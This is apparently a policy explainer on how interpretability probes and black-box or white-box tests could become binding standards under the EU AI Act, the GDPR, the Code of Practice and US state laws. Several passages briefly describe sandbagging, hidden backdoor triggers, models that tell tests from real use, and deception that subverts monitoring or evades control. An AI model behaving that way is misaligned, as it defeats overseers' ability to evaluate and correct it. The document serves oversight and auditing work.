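# Using model diagnostics in AI regulation: how interpretability and testing tools could become standards

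## What model diagnostics are and how a technical standard gains legal force

A model diagnostic is a repeatable procedure that examines an AI model to explain one of its behaviours or to detect a fault. Some diagnostics use only the model's inputs and outputs. Others read the numbers that the model computes along the way, and most of these diagnostics come from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. Researchers built such tools mainly to understand and debug models, but a regulator needs a test that a company can pass or fail and that gives two auditors the same result.

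Whether a diagnostic can serve that purpose depends on both the tool and the law. A technical document doesn't bind anyone by itself, but it gains legal force when a statute, a regulator or a contract gives it effect.

### What there is to examine in a trained model

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers. In a series of steps called layers, the model multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, and adds the results. The final result becomes the reply. During training, the developer's software runs large amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has about eight billion weights.

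A model's weights normally stay the same from one user to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes at each layer while processing a particular message, so they vary with the message, and they disappear afterwards unless someone records them. The output is the part the user sees.

No programmer chose a model's weights one by one, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing. In a draft specification on explainability, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish AI standards jointly as ISO/IEC, separate two meanings of "black box" (ISO/IEC, 2025). A closed box is a system that gives outsiders only its outputs. An opaque box is a system that does not hold its decision process in a form intelligible to anyone. Llama 3.1 8B is not a closed box, since Meta lets people download the weights,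 but it is an opaque one. A regulator can therefore secure access to a model for an auditor, but the auditor will still need a way to understand how the model makes decisions.

### Three ways to examine a model

In a black-box test, the examiner sends inputs to the model and inspects the outputs. She might send ten thousand messages to a customer-service model and count the replies that reveal someone's home address. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard this level of access as the minimum any audit needs. Black-box testing requires little from the developer and works on any model regardless of its design, and its results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice.

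That last point holds for the inputs the examiner tries. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) object that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so examiners have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the test in advance can also adjust the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

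An analyst can instead start from the outputs and fit an explanation to them. Suppose a bank uses a complicated model to decide on loans. The analyst collects several thousand of its decisions and fits a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, that reproduces most of them. People can read the tree and may learn that income and past arrears decide most cases. But the tree is a second model that stands in for the bank's. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such stand-ins approximation models and treats them as tools for deriving statements about the original. An approximation built around a single decision is accurate only for a limited part of the original model.

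The definitions in the ISO/IEC draft allow the same gap. The draft defines a rationale as the causes that affected a decision, and a justification as grounds sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected the system when it decided. Either counts as an explanation once it is expressed in a form people can understand. A bank could therefore give a rejected applicant a sufficient reason for the refusal that played no part in the model's calculation. In a report that Casper and colleagues quote, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the stricter view that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's actual process.

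White-box diagnostics use a model's weights, activations or gradients. Gradients measure how much the output would change if one number in the calculation changed slightly. An examiner with this access can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations, such as whether the text contains a telephone number. The examiner can also switch off part of the model to see whether a behaviour stops. Casper and colleagues argue that such methods make the search for rare failures more efficient and support stronger assurances about what a system has learned and can do.

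White-box readings also need checking. A probe that detects telephone numbers in the laboratory may also respond to order numbers, or miss telephone numbers in a language that its training data hardly covered. Examiners can find these errors only by testing the probe on cases with known answers. A deployed product usually has filters around the model, so an examiner still needs to test the whole system from the outside to learn what reaches the customer.

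### Explainability and interpretability

Researchers usually use "explainability" for the broad aim of giving people reasons they can follow for a system's behaviour, and "interpretability" more often for how the model works inside. Standards bodies have not consistently followed this distinction or any other. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and reported no consensus in the AI standards community on how to define either term.

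The definitions differ. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary standard, cited in Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted the ISO term but noted that people often use the two words interchangeably. ITI understands explainability as the answer to why a system made its decision.

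NIST (2021) argued that explainability and interpretability are distinct requirements. In its later *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, while interpretability covers why it did so and what the output means to the user.

ISO/IEC has also since shifted its definition of explainability from what a system expresses to what its audience understands. The 2025 draft defines explainability as the property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The draft acknowledges a "terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term to help companies comply with legal requirements, whichever term a law uses. ISO/IEC (2025) published the finished specification in September of that year.

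The difference could be expensive for a company. If a law required an "interpretable" model, a company using NIST's definition could often respond with a plain description of why the model made a particular prediction. An interpretability researcher would expect evidence about the model's computation, which requires white-box access and much more work. Drafters of such a requirement would do better to state the question the company must answer than to rely on either word.

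### How a technical document comes to bind a company

ISO/IEC standards, including the specification on explainability, and the NIST framework are voluntary, so any legal force they have must come from another source.

A test gains legal force most directly when a law names it. Casper and colleagues mention the example of New York City, which requires bias audits of automated employment decision tools, software that helps employers choose among candidates. The drawback is that the legislature may have to amend the law when a better method appears.

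Under European product law, the statute sets the required result, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard that describes how to reach it. Nannini and colleagues record that the Commission drafted such a request for AI in December 2022, addressed to the organisations CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites a requested standard in the Official Journal of the European Union, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities assume the company meets the duties the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show for itself that the method is good enough. Because of that burden, many companies will in practice treat the voluntary standard as a requirement.

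A code of practice applies to those who sign it. The EU has had one since July 2025 for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can cite the code when they have to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

Guidance from a regulator carries less weight than any of these, though companies seldom disregard it. For example, in *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, tells organisations how to explain AI decisions to the people affected. An organisation does not break the law merely by departing from such guidance, but it should expect to justify the departure to the regulator.

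A contract can also make a technical standard binding. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two checklists for public purchasing of AI, one from the World Economic Forum and one in the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive calls for testing training data for unintended bias. If a government department writes that test into a purchase contract, a supplier that skips it breaches the contract and may not be paid.

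An insurance condition would have a similar effect. An insurer could cover a retailer against claims over leaked customer data only if the retailer runs an agreed test every three months. A retailer that let the tests lapse might not be covered when a claim arrived.

### From legal duty to consequence

All of these routes can give legal force to a requirement without specifying what to measure. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* states, "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." To make a duty checkable, someone has to turn it into a measurable question, choose a test method, and set an acceptance rule that separates a pass from a fail. The tester then reports the result, which must have a consequence.

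A retailer might use a model to answer customer service messages. Customers type in their names, addresses and telephone numbers, often without being asked. The retailer must not mishandle this personal data, so it uses a probe to flag the data for removal before any further processing.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes such a system, which the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese technology group Rakuten built in 2025 for Rakuten's AI agents. Each message goes to both the main model and a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe reads the activations from a middle layer of the smaller model and labels each token (a word or part of a word) as belonging to a name, an address, a telephone number, an email address or none of these. The developers trained the probe on artificial messages to avoid using real customers' data, and their priority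 was to miss as little personal information as possible.

Goodfire reports that the probe scored 96% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed items and false alarms. When the developers asked the same small model to find the personal data, its answers scored 51%, so the activations evidently held information that the answers did not convey. A conventional text classifier that the developers had trained for the task did as well as the probe or better, so these results do not show that a probe is the best tool.

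The probe detects personal data only in incoming messages. If the main model had memorised somebody's address from its training data and might repeat it to a stranger, the probe would not detect that risk, and the retailer would need to test the main model separately.

The table follows the retailer's duty from the law to the consequence. The numbers in the acceptance rule are only illustrative.

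| Step | The customer-service example |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | The retailer must not mishandle customers' personal data. |
| Measurable question | What share of the personal data in customers' messages does the probe flag, and how often does it flag harmless text? |
| Test method | Run the probe on messages in which people have already marked every item of personal data, and compare. |
| Acceptance rule | The probe misses at most 10 items in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on at most 20 in 1,000 harmless messages. |
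| Report | The tester states both error rates, the versions of the probe and the model, and the source and languages of the messages. |
| Consequence | After a pass the retailer may keep the system running. After a fail it must repair or withdraw the system, and the regulator can enforce this. |

Each step can leave out part of the duty. ISO/IEC (2022) defines personal data as any information that someone can link to a person, directly or indirectly. A message that mentions a rare illness and a small village may fit that definition but contain none of the four types of data that the Rakuten probe detects. A probe could pass the test perfectly while the retailer failed in its duty. Some duties may not yield a measurable question at all. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) points out that certain effects of AI become visible only over a long period, which makes them hard to audit.

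The choice of test messages also matters. Goodfire compared several kinds of probe, and performance dropped much more for some than for others when the messages changed from artificial to real. A probe could have passed a test that used only artificial messages and then performed badly in use.

Even the definition of a hit can change how the tools compare. The developers scored each tool by two rules. When a tool had to mark exactly the right words, the probe that Rakuten adopted found about as many items as the conventional classifier. When marking at least half of an item was enough, the classifier did better. An acceptance rule that specified only "95% detection" would let the retailer choose the scoring rule that favored its product.

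The tester doesn't control the last step, which is acting on the result. According to Diakopoulos, audits produce information for others to act on, and in a strong audit the auditor discloses the questions, the thresholds and the limits of the data. If no regulator, customer or insurer has the power to act on a failed test, the retailer can file the report away and leave the system running.

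## Which duties in EU law a diagnostic could help to meet

The AI Act requires some companies to make their systems' output interpretable and to document how the systems work. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. A white-box diagnostic could supply evidence that a company has met all of these duties, although the Act does not require any company to run one. The diagnostic's legal weight depends on who owes the duty, when the duty applies and who checks compliance.

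The Act's most demanding product rules cover high-risk AI systems. Some are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate. Others are high-risk because they serve a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit decisions. The retailer's customer-service assistant would normally fall outside both groups, but a bank's credit-scoring system belongs to the second. If a software firm develops that system and sells it to the bank, the Act treats the firm as the provider and the bank as the deployer, with different duties for each.

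### New dates for high-risk systems

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The main reasons given in the recitals are that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14 or Annex IV.

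Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If the software firm sells its first credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A provider that retrains such a model will have to judge whether the change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Diagnostics that help to meet these duties will therefore be used first on new and significantly redesigned systems.

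The duties themselves may change for products under Annex I. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where sector law already protects people equally well, and it can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. The European Union also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law.

### Interpretable output under Articles 13 and 14

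Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. The software firm might show the bank how much income, past arrears and length of employment each contributed to a score.

Article 13 sets no standard for how closely such an explanation must match the model's computation. It requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is, but does not expressly require the provider to state how accurate the explanations are. If the firm relies on an approximation such as a small decision tree, the bank may get the wrong reason for some applicants' scores. A diagnostic could measure how often this happens. A tester with black-box access can change one input, such as arrears, and record whether the score moves as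 the explanation predicts. With white-box access, she can also switch off the parts of the model that seem to carry the information about arrears and check whether the score changes.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it interpret its output correctly. Paragraph 4(c) gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to naming a diagnostic. The wording may also make the duty more demanding over time, since a provider that has no usable tool in 2027 may have several in 2030. But the tools are only an example, and the provider has to enable oversight only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

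Even a very accurate diagnostic would not prove compliance with Article 14, because the duty concerns what people understand, and a loan officer can misread a correct breakdown of a score. The provider would also need to test loan officers on cases with known errors, giving the diagnostic to only some of them, and compare how many errors each group catches.

### Technical documentation under Annex IV

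Before the provider sells the system, it must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and contains at least the elements in Annex IV. Point 2(b) covers the general logic of the system, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters".

That last phrase is ambiguous. In machine learning, parameters are usually the weights, which are far too numerous to describe one by one. The drafters may have meant the input variables or the design settings, in which case an ordinary sensitivity test, which measures how the output responds to each input, would probably be enough. If they meant the model's internals, the provider would need evidence about its components. Researchers have tested circuits (subsets of components said to carry out one behaviour) as evidence for Annex IV.

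Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The error rates of an explanation tool would fit naturally in this assessment. A provider that only states that its product has an explanation feature has not assessed that feature.

Small and medium-sized companies, and now slightly larger "small mid-caps", may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and outside assessors must accept. If the form has no field for results from tests of explanations, many providers will have little reason to run such tests.

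Few outsiders will see the documentation before a system goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, the rules on outside assessment currently concern only biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. The software firm would assess its credit-scoring system itself, and an authority might read the file only later, after a complaint. Much therefore depends on the harmonised standards now in preparation and on Commission guidance. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could settle how much detail about the model an explanation must include. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines, which the Commission must publish by 1 August 2027, on how the Act's risk and quality management rules fit with those of product law.

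A provider may also lack the access it needs for its own diagnostics. Suppose the software firm built its product on another company's language model and can reach that model only over the internet. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. The European Union made breaches of this duty finable in 2026. The article does not mention activations or weights, so the firm would have to argue that it cannot comply without access to them.

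### Explanations for the person affected

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, an applicant whom the bank turns down can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

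The starting date of this right is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, which reproduces the provision as it stood before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026. That date appears to still hold, because the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly. A bank could rely on both points against an applicant who invoked Article 86 before December 2027, and a court would have to decide.

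The applicant has a firmer basis in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision. The right is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

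In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

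A black-box diagnostic can produce that kind of answer. The tester changes the applicant's income or arrears, runs the model again and reports the point at which the result changes. The words "actually applied" matter more for other kinds of explanation, because they appear to rule out giving a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation. The judgment gives the applicant grounds to ask how the company knows its explanation is correct, though it does not require white-box access.

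Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that Article 86 therefore matters only where the GDPR gives no such right. This would be the case, for example, when a loan officer considers the model's score together with other evidence and really makes the decision herself. The explanation must then cover the part the score played in her decision, and a diagnostic of the model can supply only part of that explanation.

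### Duties and powers for general-purpose models

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the 2026 amendment does not suspend or defer the obligations of providers of general-purpose models. Those obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

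A diagnostic could add to adversarial testing where the tester cannot guess the input that sets off a fault. For instance, a probe might show that a model distinguishes tests from real use, which would cast doubt on its good behaviour in the tests. However, the article's two demands can conflict, because a new interpretability method may reflect the state of the art long before anyone has standardised it.

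The text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to evaluate a model itself. It can do this to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model. The experts may choose a diagnostic that the provider has never used.

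Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, the European Commission may request a model's weights, the access that the provider's own employees have, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. Access to the system state would cover white-box diagnostics that read or change activations. The decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the time limit, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

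Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement.

A positive diagnostic result would not by itself justify a fine, because an infringement depends on what the provider did or failed to do. The Commission might find a hidden behaviour that a careful provider could not have detected. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to the file. The provider's specialists would then have good reason to challenge the diagnostic's error rate. These powers are so new that there is no settled practice to show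 companies which diagnostic evidence the Commission will accept.

The AI Office now has similar powers over some finished products. Since the 2026 amendment, it alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can order the companies to give access to these systems and explain them, and it can bring in outside experts. It can enforce its decisions with penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

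### How the Code of Practice could make a diagnostic expected

The AI Act does not define "state of the art", but the Code of Practice does in its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. The chapter applies to signatories that provide models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have its duties.

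Measure 3.2 commits signatories to model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time. A signatory therefore cannot defend an old method merely by showing that its competitors also use it.

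Under this definition, signatories could come to be expected to use a diagnostic without any change in the law. Suppose that researchers develop a probe that reliably detects sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, and that independent groups reproduce the result on several models. In Appendix 3.2 of the Code, signatories commit to state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of such deception during evaluations. Once the probe is at the forefront of research, a signatory that does not use it will struggle to claim that its own technique is at least as advanced.

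A published improvement in probes could also oblige a company to re-examine a model already on the market, even if the company has not changed it. Under Measure 7.6, signatories update their report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example given in the measure is a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods. An update on that ground requires a new full risk assessment, which must again use state-of-the-art evaluations.

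The AI Office could follow this up by requesting documents. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations and a justification for each best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method they rely on. They do not commit to justifying every method they left out, but the AI Office can see that a method is missing and ask about it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92, and the Commission could eventually fine the company for infringing Article 55.

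### Why the expectation is uncertain

Measure 3.2 gives examples of evaluation methods, but interpretability is not among them. The examples include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, simulations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. A company could argue that the drafters knew of interpretability and left it out.

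The argument is not very strong, since the list is expressly a list of examples. Other parts of the Code also weigh against it. Appendix 3.4 provides for evaluation teams to have access to activations and gradients where appropriate, which would make little sense if no evaluation ever used them. The glossary mentions "transparency-increasing techniques" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound, although its example is legible reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

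Appendix 1.3.3 also lists a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency as a potential source of systemic risk. Signatories must consider such sources when they identify a model's risks, but they do not promise to make the model explainable. A company could record that its model is opaque, explain how that affects each risk, and rely on other safeguards.

A more serious obstacle is the Code's own demand for rigour. Appendix 3.1 requires every evaluation in a full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the sandbagging probe, the three conditions would mean roughly the following:

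- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate within the test. The sample is large enough, none of the test data was in the training data, and the probe responds to sandbagging rather than to some feature that merely accompanies it, such as the formal wording of exam questions.
- **External validity:** the result is a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A probe that has only ever detected sandbagging in models trained to sandbag has not shown this.
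- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them.

A method at the forefront of research may fail one of these conditions because it is new. A company that rejects a diagnostic for lack of external validity would be relying on the Code, and the AI Office would need evidence about the diagnostic's errors to contradict the company.

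The Code allows immature methods in the lighter-touch evaluations that signatories carry out between full assessments, because these need not meet Appendix 3. They take place at set points, for instance after a certain amount of training. A company could run an unproven probe at these points and investigate further whenever the probe flags something. This seems the most realistic way to start using diagnostics at present, because a false alarm would take up some staff time but would not decide whether the model may be sold.

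It is also unclear whether "state-of-the-art" describes the evaluation as a whole or each method within it. If it describes the whole, excellent adversarial testing may suffice without examining the model's internals. Measure 3.2 favours this reading, since it refers to state-of-the-art evaluations that use "appropriate" methods. Appendix 3.2 is stricter because it applies the phrase to the techniques themselves. A diagnostic aimed at deception during tests therefore has a stronger case for being required than one that explains the model in general. Even then, the first recital accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and another recital favours alternative means that achieve equal or better safety.

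The 2026 amendment limits the Code's legal effect. Under its recitals, codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers can rely on an adequate code to show compliance. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets Article 55, and is not bound by the Code's definition of the state of the art.

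The AI Office could remove much of this doubt by publishing guidance that names a diagnostic and the conditions for its use. Signatories have agreed to read the Code together with such guidance. In the statement published with the Code, the drafting chairs called for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance between reviews.

### The provisions side by side

The dates take the 2026 amendment into account.

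| Provision | Duty or power | Possible diagnostic | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems make the output interpretable for deployers | Test of whether explanations predict how the output changes | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I); no diagnostic named |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | Providers enable overseers to interpret the output correctly | Explanation tool with known error rates, tested with its users | Same dates; interpretation tools mentioned as an example |
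| AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Providers document the system's logic and assess the measures that help people interpret its output | Sensitivity test; possibly evidence from circuits | Same dates; mostly self-assessment for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain individual decisions to the people affected | Test of which changes in the data would alter the result | Formally from 2 August 2026; practical effect before December 2027 doubtful |
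| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Companies explain the logic of solely automated decisions | The same test, with a check that the explanation is true of the case | Binding now; individuals can enforce it in court |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools | Probe for deception in tests; search for hidden behaviours | Binding since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
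| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office may evaluate general-purpose models | Any suitable white-box or black-box diagnostic | Providers must grant access on request; fines for refusal since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 | Signatories use evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art and scientifically rigorous | Reproducible probe for sandbagging; less mature tools in lighter-touch checks | Voluntary; helps to show compliance but gives no presumption of conformity |

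## Which duties in US and UK law and in sector rules a diagnostic could help to meet

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Three US states have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe and to publish a summary of the results. Rules for lenders, banks and medical device makers cover much narrower questions, but some describe the expected evidence in more detail.

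### What three states require of frontier developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but some of the main duties in Illinois start a year later. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes the three laws as very similar except for the audits that only Illinois requires.

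In each state, a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish transparency reports, send its risk assessments to state officials and report serious incidents.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,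 or evading control.

The developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The Act doesn't name a test for either, so one developer could comply by relying on thousands of test questions and another by also examining the model's activations.

A diagnostic could still become binding through the developer's own framework. Since the developer must comply with that framework, a promise in it to run a deception probe before every release would become a legal duty. All three states allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards, so a developer would find it hard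 to ignore a published standard for a diagnostic.

However, these rules give developers a reason to promise little, because a company can't break the law by failing to run a probe it never mentioned. Even after promising a probe, a company can remove it from the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Incident reporting creates a similar problem. In Illinois, a developer must report when a model deceives the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that the incident has occurred. A probe might give the first warning, because a deceptive answer can look normal. Whether an alarm supports a reasonable belief would depend largely on the probe's error rate. If the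 probe raises a false alarm in one of every 20 harmless conversations, a single alarm is very weak evidence of deception. But a developer that does not look for deception is less likely to learn of an incident it must report.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of developers' compliance. But in Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety.

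The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, which is different from testing the model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model if tests show it could help someone build a biological weapon. The auditor can check that the developer ran the tests, reported the results to the decision-makers, and kept its commitment. It is less clear whether the auditor must also establish that the tests could detect the danger. To do so, she would need evidence about the tests' error rates and might want to run her own diagnostic.

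The Act leaves the method to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Professional bodies have written detailed standards for financial auditing, but frontier-model auditing has no settled equivalent. The first auditors will therefore have considerable freedom, and two could examine the same company in quite different ways. Auditors must at least describe their methodology and the information they reviewed, so a reader may be able to see whether an audit included diagnostics.

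Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. The Act does not mention weights or activations, so an auditor who wants white-box access would have to show that the audit requires it. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict her notes.

The developer must publish the report and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact both to protect trade secrets and security. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. A regulator might therefore learn that a diagnostic revealed a problem without learning how the diagnostic worked or how often it was wrong.

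### How California will choose auditors

California has started with auditors, through SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Under the law, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation and set up procedures for suspending or removing an organisation.

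Applicants must submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. An applicant could propose a probe or a search for hidden behaviours, and the agency would consider it together with the applicant's qualifications. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methodologies. These summaries could give California a record of which diagnostics auditors use.

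SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, but it gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The developer could point to a diagnostic it had run properly, and the claimant could reply that the diagnostic was unsuitable for detecting the fault that caused the harm.

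The law firm summary *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* describes the companion law, AB 1405, as creating a state registry and registration duties for people and organisations that conduct AI audits. The registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, but an auditor who meets them may still choose a poor test.

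### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team must check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently, and a board committee must oversee the process.

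Diagnostics have a clearer role in the promise to monitor alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) than in the Illinois audit. The outside auditor must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If a company uses a probe to detect hacking attempts, the auditor could plant known cases and count how many the probe finds.

The accord does not require this or any other method. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing methodology. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will help write the tests for their own controls.

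After a meeting on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they know which standards to judge the controls against.

The accord could still affect companies in court. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If most large developers adopted the same diagnostic, a company that did not use it might have to explain why.

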